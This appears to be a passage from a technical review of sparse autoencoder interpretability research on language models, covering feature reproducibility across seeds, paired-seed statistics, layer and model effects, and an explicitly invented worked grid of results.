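| Claim | What repeated training has to show | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| These are the model's features | The whole dictionary returns | Refuted for the ordinary SAEs tested on language models |
| This feature reflects the model and not the seed | The feature returns in nearly every run and fires on the same tokens | True of many ordinary features, false of others |
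| The predictive objective finds new features | They return in predictive runs and are missing from several ordinary ones | Open |
| This region of activation space holds the information | The subspace returns and does better than PCA | Plausible for ordinary SAEs, but without the comparison with PCA |
| This decomposition is useful | The result on the task returns, even if the features differ | Not affected by feature matching |

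The first claim fails because two different dictionaries can't both be the complete list of the model's features. Each run may find a different part of a much longer list of real features, especially the rare ones, which would fit the theory of Peng and colleagues. But then no single dictionary contains all the model's features, and we would still need a reason to think a particular entry belongs on the list. In the ICLR 2026 version of their study, Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space".

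A dictionary can remain useful even when retraining changes its features, but *PhysSAE* (2026) supports this only indirectly. The study trained SAEs on neural networks that solve equations from physics. Matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35. Causal effects were concentrated in a few features to a similar degree across different physics networks, but the study did not establish this across SAE seeds for the same network.

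A team that uses a predictive SAE to detect prompt injections could keep one fixed dictionary, and then it wouldn't need the same features to return in another training run. If the team retrains the SAE, it can't assume that the old labels still apply. It has to match the new features to the old ones and retest the detector wherever a feature has no match.

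## Whether the gain holds across seeds, layers and models

A predictive objective can give the same gain in every training run, even if each run learns different features, or it can give a large gain in one run and none in the next. To find out which happens, researchers have to repeat the whole comparison, training a new predictive SAE and a new baseline each time.

### Pairing runs by seed

The two SAEs in each repetition should share a seed, so that they start from the same weights and, where possible, see the same data in the same order. The result of each repetition is then a difference:

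dᵢ = score of the predictive SAE with seed i − score of the baseline with seed i

Pairing helps if a seed that suits one SAE tends to suit the other. If the scores of both methods vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and their correlation is ρ, the difference has a standard deviation of

s√(2(1 − ρ))

For s = 0.02, this is 0.028 when ρ is 0 and 0.013 when ρ is 0.8. In the correlated case, five pairs are as informative as 25 unrelated runs of each method.

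How much paired runs can share depends on the methods. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* matches the number of tokens per step and the number of steps, but trains the BatchTopK SAE on shuffled single tokens, the Temporal SAE on pairs of adjacent tokens, and the Persistent SAE on sequences of 256 tokens. The batches therefore differ even with the same seed. A shared seed can still fix the starting weights and the choice of documents. If the scores are uncorrelated, pairing does very little harm.

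Researchers should report every difference, including those from failed runs. Suppose the gain is 0.05 in four pairs and −0.15 in a fifth, where the predictive SAE collapsed. The average gain is 0.01, but it rises to 0.05 if the team drops the fifth pair. Anyone who trains a single predictive SAE also risks a collapse, so the average should include the failed run unless the team had a rule for restarting such runs that users could also follow.

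Picking the best run is just as misleading. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of five runs beats the average run by about 1.16s on average. With s = 0.02, the best of five predictive SAEs would beat a typical baseline by about 0.023 even if the objective had no effect.

### What three or five seeds can show

If the objective has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that the predictive SAE wins every time is then

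three wins in three pairs: (1/2)³ = 1/8

five wins in five pairs: (1/2)⁵ = 1/32

These figures apply if the team predicted the direction of the difference. If it would also have reported a consistent loss as a finding, they double to 1/4 and 1/16. A team that scores three pairs on eight measures can expect the predictive SAE to win all three pairs on one measure by chance.

Counting wins ignores their size. A 95% confidence interval for the average gain uses the standard deviation of the differences, s_d:

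average difference ± t · s_d / √n

The multiplier t is large when n is small, because a few differences give a poor estimate of s_d. The interval extends 2.48s_d to either side with three pairs, 1.24s_d with five and 0.72s_d with ten, so going from three pairs to five halves its width. The formula assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution. Five differences are too few to confirm this, but printing them all lets readers spot an outlier.

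Comparing five runs of one method in pairs, for instance to measure how similar their dictionaries are, gives ten scores that aren't independent, because each run is used in four of them. Suppose each score is the sum of one contribution from each of its two runs, and each run's contribution has variance v. The average of the ten scores then has a variance of 0.8v, whereas the average of ten independent scores would have a variance of 0.2v, so the true standard error is twice the one calculated by assuming independence. Comparing each of five predictive SAEs with each of five baselines has the same problem, since it produces 25 differences from ten runs.

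### Features and test examples are not training runs

On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues report explanation scores of 0.81 ± 0.17 for the Temporal SAE and 0.85 ± 0.15 for the BatchTopK SAE. They call the ± values standard deviations but don't say what varies. Their procedure scores each feature separately, so the values most likely describe how much scores vary across features within one dictionary.

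A reader who took them for variation between training runs would dismiss the gap of 0.04 as noise. But if the spread is over features, the uncertainty of each average also depends on how many features the researchers scored. With 1,000 features per dictionary, for example, the difference would have a standard error of

√((0.17² + 0.15²) / 1,000) = 0.007

The gap is more than five times as large, so the features of this BatchTopK dictionary would almost certainly have the higher average score.

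Even then, we couldn't conclude that the contrastive loss lowers explanation scores. The average score of a newly trained dictionary varies for two reasons:

variance of the average = variance between runs + (variance between features / number of features)

Scoring more features shrinks only the last term. If average scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.028. The gap of 0.04 would then be only 1.4 standard deviations, no matter how many features the researchers scored.

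Wang and colleagues state more clearly, in their appendix, that their intervals describe variation over examples or features for fixed dictionaries. For the share of high-level features, the interval method they name gives about 32% to 38% for Mean-Chunk and 15% to 20% for BatchTopK. Most of their other intervals come from 10,000 random resamples of the test data, which can't show how much results vary between training runs.

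Their classification test with few labels uses five seeds, and they subtract the BatchTopK accuracy within each seed before averaging. This is the right way to pair, but the seeds change only which labelled documents the probes receive, not the SAEs. A paper that reports "five seeds" therefore has to specify whether they are for SAE training, for a probe or for the choice of test examples.

### Why layers and models need separate treatment

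The choice of seed is arbitrary, so an average over seeds is a sensible estimate of what the next training run will give. An average over layers is less informative, because users choose a layer on purpose and the objective may work differently at each one. Suppose the gain is 0.04 at an early layer, 0.03 at a middle layer and −0.04 at a late one. The average is 0.01, which matches none of the three SAEs, and a reader who saw only that average would miss the harm at the late layer.

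Models matter most for claims about language models in general. If a study averages the gain over M models, with L layers per model and S seeds per layer, the average has a variance of

σ²(models)/M + σ²(layers)/(M·L) + σ²(seeds)/(M·L·S)

Suppose the gain varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 between models, 0.02 between layers of one model and 0.01 between seeds.

| Models | Layers per model | Seeds per layer | Pairs of SAEs | Standard error |
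|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.0164 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 600 | 0.0163 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.0119 |

Using twenty times as many seeds barely changes the error in the general claim, while adding two more models reduces it with fewer than half the original runs. Even the reduced error is optimistic, because the formula treats the models as a random sample, when in practice researchers choose small open models that others have already studied.

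### An objective whose effect depends on depth

Moon and colleagues provide the best available example of a predictive objective that helps at one depth and hurts when added at others, though they trained language models, not SAEs. As in the contrastive tests described earlier, they split a model into blocks with separate losses. A small auxiliary network after each block except the last predicted either the next token or the next two.

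They measured how much worse the finished model predicted the next token than an ordinarily trained model. For a model with 400 million parameters and four blocks, the gap was 0.075 nats when all the auxiliary networks predicted one token. Predicting two tokens at the first boundary narrowed the gap to 0.062, but doing so at every boundary widened it to 0.086. The table shows the change in the gap for all their configurations, so negative numbers are improvements.

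| Where the auxiliary networks predict two tokens | 125M parameters | 400M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, at the only boundary | −0.011 | −0.005 |
| Four blocks, first boundary | −0.004 | −0.013 |
| Four blocks, every boundary, second token weighted less at deeper ones | +0.004 | +0.011 |
| Four blocks, every boundary, equal weights | +0.007 | not run |

The effect of model size isn't consistent either. The benefit is smaller in the larger model when there are two blocks, but greater at the first boundary when there are four.

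At 400M, some of the harm from predicting two tokens at every block could come from a heavier weight on the second token and not from the deeper boundaries. When only the first block predicted two tokens, both tokens had equal weight, but when every block did so, the second token had a weight of 75% at the first boundary. With equal weights, two-token prediction at every block was still 0.011 nats worse than at the first boundary alone, but only the 125M model has this comparison.

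The improvement of 0.013 nats at 400M is roughly five times the run-to-run noise of 0.0025 nats, but that noise estimate comes from a single pair of runs with 125M parameters and two blocks. If two differences come from the same normal distribution around zero, the first is at least five times as large as the second about 12% of the time. Every configuration also has only one seed. The change goes in the same direction at both model sizes, which gives some further support.

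Moon and colleagues suggest that information about later tokens is useful in early layers, when many layers remain to use it, but competes with information about the next token near the output. This is plausible but untested. An SAE doesn't change the language model, so its predictive objective may not depend on depth in the same way. But Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable part of their code never became dominant at a late layer of Llama, so depth can matter for predictive SAEs too. A study should include at least one early, one middle and one late layer.

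### One method trained by two teams

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* partly repeated the Temporal SAE experiment, retraining the Temporal SAE and the BatchTopK baseline on the same layers of the same two models. The table shows the Temporal SAE's score minus the baseline's in each study. "Live features" is the share of features that fire at least once on the test texts.

| Measure | Pythia, original | Pythia, retrained | Gemma, original | Gemma, retrained |
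|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Explanation score | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Live features | +0.03 | −0.12 | +0.12 | −0.17 |

The Temporal SAE reconstructed less well in all four comparisons. On Gemma, the retrained version left about 11% more variance unexplained than its baseline (7% to 15%, allowing for rounding), so the loss in reconstruction may be larger than in the original figures.

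The advantage in live features reversed on both models. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE hardly changed, with 78% live features in the original and 75% in the retrained version. But the baseline rose from 66% to 92%, so the original advantage depended on a baseline with many inactive features. Running more seeds with the same baseline settings would not have revealed this.

The studies also disagree about how well the Temporal SAE's high-level features separate exam questions by subject. The two-dimensional maps from Bhalla and colleagues show clear separation, but the map in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* shows only limited separation. Such maps depend on their settings, so the second map is weak evidence against the original claim. Repeating the original probes would be a better test.

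This comparison varies the loss weights and the judges of the explanations as well as the seed. Results that agree despite these changes are more robust than results that agree only across seeds, but the cause of any disagreement is harder to find.

### What the published studies repeat

The table shows how far three studies of predictive SAEs repeated their own training.

| Method | Repeated SAE training | Main models and layers | Claim that the repetition supports |
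|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | No number of seeds given | Pythia-160M, layer 8; Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | These dictionaries beat their baselines on the subject and source probes in two models |
| Persistent SAE | Other initialisations, sequence lengths and model sizes, for the spread of λ | Pythia-160M, layer 8; Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Training repeatedly finds many fast features and a few slow ones |
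| Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk | No repeated runs reported | Qwen3.5-9B-Base, layer 21 | These dictionaries beat their baselines at this layer |
| Joint-Chunk | Three seeds, without their spread | Qwen3.5-9B-Base, layer 21 | Chunk-level training finds more high-level features at this layer |

Bhalla and colleagues repeated their probes on Wikipedia and web text, and found the same trends on both models. The gain is therefore not limited to exam questions, but these tests used the same dictionaries as before. Agreement between two models is mild evidence for the method, since a method with no effect would win on both with probability 1/4. The ablations are the best evidence that the contrastive loss causes the gain, but they cover only Pythia. For Llama, there is only a plot from a partly trained dictionary.

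*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports similar distributions of λ across initialisations, but this may mean different starting values of λ rather than different random seeds. The main table has ± values, mostly 0.01 or 0.02, which its caption doesn't explain. If they come from repeated training runs, differences of 0.01 in FVE between the methods are too small to interpret. The prompt-injection result shows that slow features can retain such signals, but it comes from one layer of one model, which is too little evidence that they usually do.

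Wang and colleagues' sweep over the weight on the neighbouring passage serves as an informal repetition. With the three additional weights, between 29.5% and 34.4% of features were high-level, compared with about 17% for the token-level baselines. Each weight required new training, so the higher share is unlikely to be an accident of one run. This supports encoding whole chunks, but it doesn't separate the effect of prediction from that of averaging. Cross-Chunk has no comparable sweep.

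In the main results of all three studies, each model contributes a single layer. They therefore can't show whether a gain reverses with depth.

### A worked grid

Suppose a team trains predictive and ordinary SAEs on an early, a middle and a late layer of two models, A and B, with five paired seeds per layer. It measures the gain in incremental prediction against a minimum of 0.02 set in advance. The invented results below are in hundredths of R², so the minimum becomes 2.0.

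| Model and layer | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 to 3.4 | Supported |
| A, middle | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 | Supported |
| A, late | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.5 | Refuted |
| B, early | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.1 | Undecided |
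| B, middle | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.5 | Supported |
| B, late | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.6 | Refuted |

For the middle layer of model A, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.42, so the interval has a half-width of 1.24 × 0.42 ≈ 0.5 and runs from 4.5 to 5.5. The intervals in the other rows are calculated the same way.

The predictive SAE wins 23 of the 30 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.2, but the rows show that it fails at the late layers and that in model A it makes prediction worse. A paper that reported only the number of wins and the average gain could claim that the method passes its test.

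With six intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value can be as high as 30%. The team uses the Bonferroni correction, which widens each interval from 1.24 to 2.17 standard deviations on either side. All six conclusions stay the same, although the interval for the late layer of model A now ends only just below zero.

The early layer of model B has five wins in five pairs, but that isn't enough to establish a gain of at least 2.0. More seeds would hardly help, because if the true average is 2.1 and the spread stays the same, it would take about 250 pairs to show that the gain exceeds 2.0. The team can report a gain of about 2, with its interval.

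The grid supports the claim that the objective improves incremental prediction at the middle layers, by about 0.05 in model A and 0.04 in model B. It refutes the claim that the method works at every layer of either model. It provides only two examples for a claim about language models in general. If the team decided to focus on the middle layers after seeing the grid, it should confirm the result with new seeds, and preferably in a third model.

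### A design for a small budget

The full grid requires 60 SAEs. A smaller design trains five pairs at the most important layer and one pair at each of the other five layers, or 20 SAEs in all. The team estimates the noise from the five pairs at the most important layer and applies that estimate to the single pairs. The 95% interval for a single difference extends 2.78 standard deviations on either side, or about 1.2 with the spread from the middle layer of model A.

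| Layer with a single pair | Difference, seed 1 | Approximate interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 3.1 | 1.9 to 4.3 | Undecided |
| A, late | −1.2 | −2.4 to 0.0 | Refuted |
| B, early | 2.4 | 1.2 to 3.6 | Undecided |
| B, middle | 4.3 | 3.1 to 5.5 | Supported |
| B, late | 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | Refuted |

The team still detects the failure at the late layers and the success in a second model with a third of the training. The weak point is that this assumes the noise is the same everywhere. In the full grid, the early layer of model B had a standard deviation of 0.82, almost twice the borrowed value.

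The team can decide in advance to add four pairs to any layer whose interval contains the minimum, and to judge those layers by the new pairs alone. Here this adds 16 SAEs, for a total of 36. Without such a rule, the team might be tempted to stop as soon as a favourable seed appears.

Researchers can also save computation by recording the activations of all three layers in one pass through the language model and reusing them for every seed. Training each SAE for less time is riskier, because the methods may learn at different speeds and their ranking could change with more training. A team that can train only three pairs should train them all at one layer of one model and limit its claim to that layer.
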